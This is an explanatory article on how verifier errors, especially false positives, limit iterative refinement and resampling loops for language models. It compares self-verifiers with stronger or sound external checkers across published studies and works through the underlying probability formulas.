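# Strong External Verifiers and Weak Self-Verifiers: How False Positives Affect Iterative Refinement

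## How does a refinement loop work, and what can its verifier get wrong?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often gets a question wrong at the first attempt and right at a later one, so a refinement loop gives it more attempts. The model answers, something checks the answer, and the model revises if the check fails, until an answer passes or the loop reaches a round limit. Researchers use such loops for arithmetic, code, planning and writing, and *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) credits pipelines of this kind with recent breakthroughs on mathematical olympiad problems and frontier mathematics.

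The generator is the model that writes the answers, and the verifier is whatever judges them. If the generator judges its own answers, usually under a different prompt, it is called a self-verifier. Any other judge, such as another language model or an ordinary program, is an external verifier. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and these two errors cause quite different problems.

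### One loop, step by step

For example, a printer runs for 15 minutes at 12 pages a minute, then for 10 minutes at 8 pages a minute. How many pages does it print?

The generator works out 12 × 15 as 170, adds 80, and answers 250. The verifier reads the question and the working, rejects the answer, and writes a critique that corrects 12 × 15 to 180. The generator receives the question, its old answer and the critique, and writes a revision, 180 + 80 = 260. The verifier accepts the revision, so the loop stops and returns 260.

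If the verifier had accepted 250, this false acceptance would have ended the loop, and no later round could have corrected the error. If it had caught that error but then rejected 260, this false rejection would have made the loop run another round, with the generator told to fix a correct answer. The generator might or might not have returned to 260.

The verifier in this example produced a verdict (accept or reject) and a critique (what is wrong). In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) treat these as separate jobs and point out that either can introduce errors. To see how much the critique matters, they gave GPT-4 a checking program whose verdicts and critiques were always correct, and varied how much the program revealed. On graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two neighbours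 match, GPT-4 solved 38 of 100 problems when told only that an answer was wrong, 37 when told the first error and 34 when told every error. They conclude that the amount of feedback makes very little difference. That seems too strong for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, where naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87.

The verdict and the critique can come from different sources. In the system that Ishay and Lee (2026) describe in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, a language model translates a puzzle into a logic program, a solver runs the program, and the solver's output goes back to the model as feedback. The model then chooses between UPDATE and PASS, so it makes the verdict itself even though the feedback is external. Average accuracy across five models was 78.0%, compared with 51.3% for the same models without the solver. Because that gain reflects the whole system,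 it is little evidence of how good the verdicts were.

The verdict is the main subject of what follows, because it alone decides when the loop stops, and so which answer comes out.

### Four outcomes and the rates they define

An answer is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. Here they are for 100 first answers, with invented numbers:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
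|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Everything else comes from this table.

- Generator accuracy, p, is the share of first answers that are right: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The true positive rate, t, is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts: 54 of 60, or 90%. The remaining 10%, 1 − t, is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts: 12 of 40, or 30%.
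- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right: 54 of 66, or 82%.
- The likelihood ratio, t/f, is how many times likelier a right answer is to pass than a wrong one: 0.9/0.3, or 3.

The verifier gain is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which is 22 points here. This is the most a loop can add to accuracy by resampling (drawing a new, independent answer after each rejection instead of revising the old one).

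Precision matters most to whoever receives the answer, but it is not a property of the verifier alone. In symbols,

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the same verifier checks answers to harder questions, and only 20 answers in 100 are right, it accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so its precision drops from 82% to 43%. Its likelihood ratio, t/f, stays the same. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by this ratio. With p at 60%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and with p at 20%, they rise from 0.25 to 0.75.

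The ratio also makes it possible to compare verifiers that fail in opposite ways. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, cites a language model that judged answers to competition mathematics with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a smaller model trained to score answers, which had 2.0% false positives but rejected 39.2% of right answers. If those percentages are shares of wrong and of right answers, the likelihood ratios are about 2.5 and 30. The scoring model throws away far more good work, and yet its acceptance is worth about twelve times as much as evidence. (The comparison flatters it somewhat, perhaps, since its test used artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to catch than natural mistakes.)

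### Why overall accuracy misleads

A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, can be high even when it accepts most wrong answers. Suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 88 of those 90 but also 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The verifier is 90% accurate, the same as one that accepts every answer, yet it accepts 80% of wrong answers. Its precision is 88/96, or 91.7%, so the accepted answers are right less than two percentage points more often than the generator's answers overall.

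Real verifiers behave like this. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports results for a model built on Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's open-weight model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The verifier accepted all 385 right answers and 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Its accuracy was 80%, but its false positive rate was 87%. Keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share that are right (the precision) from 77.0% to just 79.4%.

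A verifier can also fail by rejecting too many correct answers. A low false positive rate doesn't make it useful if its true positive rate is even lower. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 graph colourings, it was correct on 72% of them and accepted only 25 of the 382 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 6.5%. But it also accepted only 5 of the 118 right ones, a true positive rate of 4.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. A colouring that GPT-4 accepted was therefore less likely to be right than one picked at random (17% against 24%).

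### The same words for different quantities

Papers use "false positive" and "false accept" for several fractions that differ greatly in size. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 both write and check Blocksworld plans in a loop, then graded the final plans with VAL, a reliable program. Of 100 plans, GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Those 38 are 84% of the invalid plans, 41% of the accepted plans and 38% of all plans. The paper's false positive rate is the 84% figure, which matches f as defined above.

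The 84% figure comes from the plans left at the end of the loop, after it had replaced the invalid plans that GPT-4 rejected in earlier rounds. Final plans therefore underrepresent the mistakes GPT-4 catches, and 84% probably overstates how often it would accept a fresh wrong plan. On a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones, or 19%. Selection may not explain the whole gap, since the plans and prompts may also have differed, but the 84% is still unsuitable for a formula that expects a rate for first answers.

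The false positive rate in *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), a paper about wrapping models in error-checking code, is harder to interpret. The abstract reports that models accept a wrong answer "in at least 76% of cases", while an appendix defines the rate as a fraction of problems rather than of wrong answers. Two of the models solved about 15% of the problems when they answered directly. If a model with that accuracy wrongly accepted 76 answers in 100 problems, it would be accepting 76 of its 85 wrong answers, an f of 89%.

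Some papers reverse the labels. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a positive result means that the verifier flagged an error, so recall is the share of wrong answers flagged (1 − f) and specificity is the share of right answers accepted (t). A "false positive" there is a right answer that the verifier rejected. *Variation in Verification* (2025) keeps t as the true positive rate but reports the true negative rate, 1 − f, instead of f.

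### External, stronger, sound

"External", "stronger" and "sound" describe different properties of a verifier that are easy to confuse. An external verifier is one other than the generator. A stronger verifier is more capable at the task. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its false positive rate f is zero.

A verifier can be external without being sound or being stronger at the task than the model it checks. The graph-colouring checker that Stechly and colleagues used is a single Python loop that confirms that the two ends of each connection have different colours. It is external and sound, but it cannot colour a graph, so it is much weaker than GPT-4 at the task itself. A large language model that checks a small one's essays is external and stronger, but will still accept some bad essays. A small model trained only to spot errors in a large model's answers would be external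 and weaker.

A sound verifier can still reject correct answers. One that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Completeness means never rejecting a correct answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) notes that rule-based checks can fail when two expressions mean the same thing, such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes".

A verifier with a sound logical checker can still produce false positives if another component gives the checker the wrong text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a verifier that uses logic to test whether a model's output obeys its instructions, with GPT-4.1 handling some of the steps before the logical check. The paper attributes the verifier's 23 false positives to GPT-4.1, which altered the text instead of copying it to the checker.

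### From self-feedback to outside signals

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, gave itself feedback and revised, for up to four rounds or until the feedback signalled a stop. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, mostly from tasks such as dialogue and rewriting, where judges compared outputs by preference. On mathematics the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. *Self-Refine* attributes this to the models' failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of answers. ChatGPT's first answers were right 74.8% of the time, so even if every answer it faulted was wrong, it accepted about 76% of the wrong ones, which is a lower bound on f.

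*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the loop into an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that judges the result and a Self-Reflection model that writes the critique. The paper reports 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone, and a 20% improvement on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. For programming, the Evaluator used unit tests that the model wrote itself. On HotPotQA, it compared each answer with the true one, which is not available in practice.

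*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises without outside feedback and decides for itself whether to keep its answer. On a sample of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. When the loop used the true answers to determine when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. That loop could not lower accuracy because it never revised a correct answer. The paper also revisited a Self-Refine task that asks for a sentence containing a long list of words. With a clearer prompt for the first draft, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

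*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no convincing case, on general tasks, of a model correcting itself using feedback it produced by prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks with unusually easy checks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models could revise well enough when the feedback was reliable, but they had trouble producing reliable feedback. Feedback here includes both the verdict and the critique, and some failures come from the critique. When Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures by hand, 33% came from feedback that misplaced the error, 61% from feedback that proposed a bad fix, and only 6% from a faulty revision after good feedback.

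Newer models and targeted training have since changed some of these results. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside help. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task but rose by up to 27.6 points in others. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that lets a model benefit from its own critiques with no external critic.

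## What happens when a stronger verifier replaces the model's own check?

Researchers can measure what a verifier contributes by keeping the generator the same and swapping the verifier. In most such experiments, replacing the self-verifier with a stronger or sound one raised accuracy, usually by several points and sometimes by more than 30. But using GPT-3.5 as the verifier made a smaller model's answers much worse, and some newer models check their own plans almost as well as a program does.

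### Small models with GPT-4 as the judge

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tested two small open-weight models, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, on mathematics and common-sense questions. Each model answered a question once, a verifier accepted or rejected the answer, and the model revised a rejected answer once.

Small models revise badly without training, so the researchers first taught each one to criticise and correct its own mistakes. They sampled ten solutions to each training question and paired wrong solutions with right ones. The model then criticised the wrong solution step by step, using the right one as a hint. The researchers threw out critiques that miscopied a step or failed to arrive at the right answer, and then any that didn't lead the model to a correct revision. For Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school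 arithmetic problems, 14,499 of 56,843 critiques remained. Finally, they trained the model to write a critique of the first error and a corrected solution in one go, without the hint.

The verdicts came from three sources:

- The self-verifier was another copy of the small model, which the researchers trained on its own solutions, with labels based on the final answers. It estimated the probability that an answer was wrong. The loop revised the answer only if this probability passed a threshold, which the researchers set to maximise accuracy on separate development questions.
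- GPT-4 saw four worked examples and then judged each solution correct or incorrect.
- The true answers served as a perfect verifier, to show how much the loop could gain at most.

GPT-4 contributed only its verdict. The small model wrote the critique and the revision in every case, so the differences below come entirely from the choice of which answers to revise. These are the results for Llama, with gains in percentage points:

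| Dataset | First answers right | Self-verifier | GPT-4 | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.2% | +0.3 | +4.2 | +8.8 |
| MATH (easiest problems) | 23.8% | 0.0 | +2.7 | +7.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.7% | at most +1.0 | +2.7 | +16.5 |
| QASC | 65.9% | −0.3 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| RiddleSense | 57.6% | −0.1 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

(Three of these figures, the +8.8, the +16.5 and the "at most +1.0", come from multiplying the share of answers the verifier rejected by the share of those that ended up right.)

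Gemma gained more with GPT-4 as the verifier: 6.2 points on GSM8K, 12.1 on MATH and 7.8 on each of the three multiple-choice sets. Gemma's self-verifier added 0.4 points on GSM8K, nothing on MATH and 0.2 on QASC.

The self-verifiers achieved so little because they rejected few answers. On GSM8K, 62.8% of Llama's first answers were wrong, but its self-verifier rejected only 19.0% of all answers. Even if all those rejections were correct, it accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, it rejected 3.0% of answers when 30.3% were wrong, so its false positive rate was 90% or more. These rates depend on the threshold as well as on how well the model could spot errors. Because the verifier was so unreliable, the threshold that gave the best accuracy was apparently one that accepted almost all answers.

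GPT-4 rejected 63.3% of Llama's GSM8K answers, very close to the share that were wrong. It was less well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it rejected 38.8%. It must have sent back at least 12% of the right answers there for revision, which may be why it achieved so little of the possible gain.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the verifier more than the model's ability to revise. Their training curves support this. With GPT-4 or the true answers as the verifier, Llama's accuracy rose as it trained on more critiques, up to about 10,000, but with the self-verifier it stayed flat. The conclusion holds only for models that have learned to revise, however. Without the special training, Gemma gained 1.4 points on GSM8K even from perfect verdicts, compared with 11.1 after training.

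The experiment is useful because it isolates the effect of the verifier's verdict, but the system is not a sensible way to do arithmetic. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 by itself, it got 95.5% of a sample of similar problems right, while the best GPT-4-verified loop here reached 42.5% on GSM8K.

### When an external model made the answers worse

In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers also tried GPT-3.5 as a verifier. They started with a better version of Llama, trained further on its own correct solutions, whose first answers on GSM8K were right 42.7% of the time.

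| Verifier | F1 score of verdicts | Final accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verifier | 47.3 | 42.8% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5% | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5, ten verdicts combined | 63.6 | 38.1% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3% | +3.6 |
| True answers | 100.0 | 51.4% | +8.7 |

GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision with the share of cases it catches, than the self-verifier. But using GPT-3.5 as the verifier lowered the loop's performance by 11.2 points.

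Accuracy falls only when a revision makes a right answer wrong, so the whole loss must come from right answers that GPT-3.5 rejected and Llama then changed to wrong ones. These amount to at least 11.2 of the original 42.7 points, so GPT-3.5 rejected at least 26% of the right answers. GPT-3.5 had no threshold like the one that protected the self-verifier from this kind of damage, and adding one would quite possibly have removed most of the loss. GPT-4 had no threshold either, but its verdicts were accurate enough not to need one.

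So a verifier's score on a separate test can be a poor guide to how well it will work in a loop. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on a very different task, in which models edit TikZ code that describes drawings and imperfect verifiers inspect the resulting images. The same verifier helped some generators and hindered others. The paper recommends measuring final success and stopping behaviour inside the loop, and giving priority to reducing false positives.

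### GPT-4 with a sound checker for puzzles

Two older studies replaced GPT-4's check of its own work with a sound verification program. They show how well iterative refinement can work when every verdict is correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 40 with a single plan, 55 when it checked and revised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when the program VAL did the checking. In 38 of the self-checking loop's 45 failures, GPT-4 accepted an invalid plan and stopped too soon. The loop ran for an average of 3.5 rounds. The improvement from 40 to 55 isn't necessarily due to GPT-4's checking, because the loop also gave it more attempts.

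VAL supplied better critiques as well as better verdicts. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a smaller test on 50 problems in which VAL reported only whether the plan was valid. GPT-4 solved 74% of them. If these problems were as hard as those in the main test, accurate verdicts alone account for 19 points of the 33-point gap between self-checking and the full VAL loop.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, the published version of the graph-colouring study above, extended the comparison to four kinds of puzzle. Besides graph colouring and Blocksworld, they used Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with obscure names for the actions and objects. Each score is out of 100 problems:

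| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker names first error | Sound checker, same question asked up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles. With 100 problems per puzzle, the drops from 5 to 3 and from 4 to 0 could easily be chance, but the drop from 16 to 2 on graph colouring probably isn't.

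False rejections explain much of that drop. GPT-4 rejected nearly all valid colourings, and on Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans while accepting only 0.5% of invalid ones. A loop that never accepts an answer returns its latest one at the round limit. Later answers tended to be worse, so GPT-4 would have done better to stop after its first attempt.

On Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of right ones. However, the researchers had constructed 3,000 of the 3,071 wrong expressions by altering correct ones or assembling random ones, and GPT-4 had written only the other 71. The paper's breakdown by type implies that GPT-4 accepted about 295 of the constructed errors (10%) and 25 of its own (35%). The 35% comes from a small sample, but it is the relevant rate for a self-verifier, which checks the model's own answers.

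The critiques were unreliable too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly rejected an expression but then gave (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53, as the right one. A loop that acts on such advice can do worse than its verdicts alone would suggest, so the gap between the self-checking and sound-checking columns reflects errors in both verdicts and critiques.

The last column of the table shows the results without critiques. GPT-4 received the original question again, with no mention of its earlier attempts, until the sound checker accepted an answer. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this did slightly better than feedback. It kept 23 of the 33 points gained on Game of 24, and 28 of the 47 gained on Blocksworld. Allowing 25 attempts raised the scores to 42 on Game of 24, 44 on graph colouring, 72 on Blocksworld and 14 on Mystery Blocksworld.

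These gains didn't come from the extra attempts alone. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, with no checker, the scores were 6, 14, 42 and 4, about the same as asking once. GPT-4 often produced a right answer somewhere among its attempts, but it needed a reliable verifier to pick it out.

### How much better has self-checking become?

The studies of GPT-4 used a model from 2023 and mostly asked it for a quick verdict. In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues report that when GPT-4 reasoned step by step before judging Game of 24 expressions, its false positive rate fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and its false negative rate fell from 20.7% to 4.3%. The self-checking loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3, close to the 38 solved with the sound checker.

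The same change did not improve the loop's score on graph colouring or Blocksworld. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted fewer invalid plans (7.6% instead of 18.6%) but rejected more valid ones (23.9% instead of 15.5%), and the loop's score fell from 55 to 53.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much further with models from late 2024. Their loop has the same structure as the earlier ones, with up to ten rounds of critique and revision. The verification prompt is far more demanding, though. It restates the rules of the puzzle and tells the model to take each action in turn, check whether its preconditions hold, and write out the state that results. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model:

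| Puzzle | No critique | Self-critique | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Logistics is a delivery-planning puzzle, and in Mini-Grid a robot must find keys and cross rooms. On the easiest Blocksworld set, self-critique produced about 95% of the gain that the sound checker did, compared with 32% in the GPT-4 study.

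Most of the gain came from the checking instructions. On a validation set of 3–7 block problems, the loop raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5% with the full zero-example prompt, but only to 57.5% after the researchers removed the rules, the three-step procedure and the request to verify each action. With eight worked examples in the prompt, taking a majority of five verdicts raised accuracy further, from 79.7% to 84.6%.

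The 89.3% supports only limited conclusions. The prompt behind it contained eight worked examples of checking, and the researchers had used a sound validator to make sure the verdicts in those examples were correct. The gap between self-critique and the sound checker was also wider on some of the harder sets. On hard Mini-Grid problems, self-critique added 3.8 points and the sound checker added 12.6. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, didn't improve on Blocksworld at all.

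The remaining errors on Blocksworld were mostly false positives, and false rejections were very rare. Bohnet and colleagues point out that planning puzzles suit this method because the rules state everything a checker needs to know. A word problem or an essay has no comparable list of preconditions to check.

Training can improve self-verification in less clear-cut subjects. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training in verification, while training only in solving problems helped little and sometimes made their judgement worse. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model trained to assess its own mathematical proofs produced better ones as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. The project's own final verifier scored those proofs, so the result is somewhat less independent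 than one from a proof-checking program. The near-zero gains from Zhang and colleagues' self-verifiers are therefore partly a result of how those verifiers were trained, not a fixed limit on small models.

### The same candidates with two different checkers

In the studies so far, swapping the verifier often changed something else too, such as the critique or the threshold. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, kept the candidate answers, the prompt and the decision rule identical. Their system selects among answers that the generator has already written and never revises them, so it isn't a refinement loop. It works like this:

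1. A small generator, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, writes four solutions. If all four give the same answer, the system returns it.
2. If they disagree, the verifier receives one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It quotes the facts that each solution relies on, checks whether the solution uses them properly and meets the necessary conditions, and calls it sound or flawed.
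3. A fixed rule chooses a sound answer with no faults noted against it. If several qualify, the one with the most votes wins, and if none does, the majority answer stands.

The generator checked its own output in one condition, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, checked it in the other. The researchers used problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and JEEBench (harder mathematics questions), along with an altered version of each problem.

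| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Generator checks itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Best possible choice among the four | +6.1 | +12.4 | +17.9 |

On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 wrong majority answers but made 57 right ones wrong. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, 61 were corrected and 2 were made wrong. The losses from self-checking on GSM8K and MATH-500 are statistically significant, but the loss on JEEBench might be due to chance.

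The self-checkers often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one altered problem, Sara earns $4 each time she mows a lawn after the first four times. The generator quoted that condition word for word and then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

### When should a verdict overturn a vote?

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how good a verifier must be before its verdict should outweigh the vote. They used the same rule as before, that an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio, t/f.

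The number of votes an answer receives is already evidence of whether it is right. On a set of GSM8K development problems, answers with one vote out of four were right 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three votes 77.8%. These rates correspond to odds of about 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5.

Suppose that three solutions agree and one differs, and the verifier accepts the odd one out. Its odds rise from 0.11 to 0.11 × t/f. Overturning the majority makes sense only if the result is greater than 3.5, the odds for the three-vote answer. In general, writing ρ(v) for the odds that an answer with v votes is right, the verdict should win only if

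t/f > ρ(votes for the majority answer) / ρ(votes for the challenger).

For a 3–1 split, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 32.4. If one answer has two votes and two others have one each, the requirement for a one-vote challenger is 9.7. In a 2–2 tie the votes cancel out, so any ratio above 1 will do. The researchers set these thresholds before they measured any verifier. The measured rates were as follows:

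| Verifier | Rate | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator itself | t | 57.0% | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| | f | 36.5% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| | t/f | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | t | 86.7% | 60.8% | 25.0% |
| | f | 1.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| | t/f | 47.5 | 11.8 | 48.9 |

The self-checker's verdict is very weak evidence, good enough only to break ties, but the decision rule also let it overturn majorities. This suggests that restricting self-checks to ties would have avoided most of the damage, although the researchers didn't try this.

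A verifier can also reject the majority answer, which is further evidence for the challenger. If the two verdicts are independent, the rejection multiplies the ratio by (1 − f)/(1 − t). For self-checking on GSM8K, this raises the ratio from 1.6 to 2.3, still far below 9.7. The real figure is probably lower than 2.3, because both verdicts come from the same reading of the problem.

For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio exceeds 9.7 on all three benchmarks. On MATH-500, though, its ratio of 11.8 is well below the 32.4 the criterion requires for overturning a 3–1 majority. The model overturned five such majorities and was right every time. Five cases are weak evidence against the criterion, especially since the model's other 67 overturns on MATH-500, out of 72, were on closer votes, where the required ratio was much lower.

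A high likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee a large gain, as the JEEBench column shows. An acceptance from gpt-oss-120b was very strong evidence that an answer was right, but it accepted only a quarter of the right answers. In 612 of 772 cases no candidate passed, so the majority answer stood.

### The checking format, and two missing comparisons

The researchers had expected the gain to come from their structured format, with its quotations and conditions, but the format reduced it. When gpt-oss-120b simply reasoned about the same candidates and picked one or none, it beat the majority by 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points, which was 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points better than the structured version. The paper reports this as a negative result. Loosening the decision rule didn't close the gap, because under the structured prompt gpt-oss-120b approved fewer and fewer right answers as the problems got harder.

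This slightly complicates the comparison with self-checking, because the generators checked themselves only in the structured format. The nearest free-form equivalent is an older method, Universal Self-Consistency, in which the generator chooses the most consistent of its four solutions. It changed accuracy by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points, none of them statistically significant. The evidence that a small model does not reliably gain from choosing among its own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so is harmful.

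Nobody measured how well gpt-oss-120b answers the original problems itself. If it beat every selection method, there would be much less practical reason to have it judge a small model's answers. The altered problems can't settle this, because gpt-oss-120b helped vet them and only problems it solved correctly entered the test. On the original problems, which went through no such filter, its structured checks still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. It also differs from the generators in model family and training as well as size, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from its strength or from its difference from them.

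The study doesn't test whether verification helps strong generators. Three larger models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, already got 96.9% of the GSM8K problems right by majority vote. Always choosing the best of their four answers would have added only 2.1 points, so the researchers didn't run verification on them.

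## How does the false positive rate limit accuracy when answers are resampled?

Resampling is the easiest kind of loop to analyse because the final accuracy depends on only three numbers: the generator's accuracy p, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. The generator starts afresh after each rejection, so the loop excludes both the improvements a critique can bring and the errors a revision can introduce into a correct answer.

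### The limit, and how long it takes to get there

Each draw has three possible outcomes. With probability tp, the answer is right and the verifier accepts it. With probability (1 − p)f, the answer is wrong but the verifier accepts it. Otherwise, the verifier rejects the answer and the loop draws again.

If the loop can run for as long as it needs, it ends at the first acceptance, so its final accuracy is the verifier's precision:

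final accuracy = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The denominator is the chance that any one draw ends the loop, so the average number of draws is

average draws = 1 / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive both formulas for a single question. The first doesn't include the number of draws, so drawing more answers can't raise the limit, but a better generator or verifier can. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on collecting training data, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong likewise depends on the generator's ability and the verifier's defect rate, not on the sampling budget.

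As before, the odds after acceptance are t/f times the odds before.

The table compares two false positive rates for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers, first on a question that the generator gets right 40% of the time, then on one that it gets right only 5% of the time.

| Generator accuracy (p) | False positive rate (f) | t/f | Odds before | Odds after | Final accuracy | Average draws |
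|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 10% | 9 | 0.67 | 6 | 86% | 2.38 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 7% | 1.63 |
| 5% | 10% | 9 | 0.053 | 0.47 | 32% | 7.14 |

A verifier that accepts more wrong answers ends the loop sooner, so a loop that stops after one or two rounds may have a good generator or a verifier with a high false positive rate.

### Why hard questions need a much lower false positive rate

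A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers is quite useful at p = 40% but poor at p = 5%, because there are then 19 wrong answers for every right one.

For the loop to reach 86% accuracy on the harder question, the verifier would need a likelihood ratio of 114. With t at 90%, that means a false positive rate of about 0.8%, and the loop would take 19 draws on average. When p is small and t is close to 1, final accuracy is roughly p/(p + f), so the loop is right about half the time if the false positive rate equals the generator's accuracy.

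If the generator can't solve the question at all, a loop with a false positive rate of f = 10% returns a wrong answer after ten draws on average. A loop with a sound verifier rejects every answer, so it needs a round limit to keep it from using compute indefinitely.

Real sets of questions mix easy and hard ones, which lowers the limit further. Suppose that half the questions have p = 75% and half have p = 5%, so that the average is again 40%, with t = 90% and f = 10% for both. Unlimited resampling gets 96% of the easy questions right and 32% of the hard ones. The average is 64%, not the 86% that the formula gives for p = 40%, so the formula has to be applied to each question separately and the results averaged.

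Problems can vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### What false rejections cost

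With a sound verifier (f = 0), the formula gives 100% accuracy for any nonzero t. Rejecting correct answers only makes the loop longer. At p = 40%, a sound verifier takes 2.8 draws on average if it accepts 90% of correct answers, and 5.6 if it accepts 45%.

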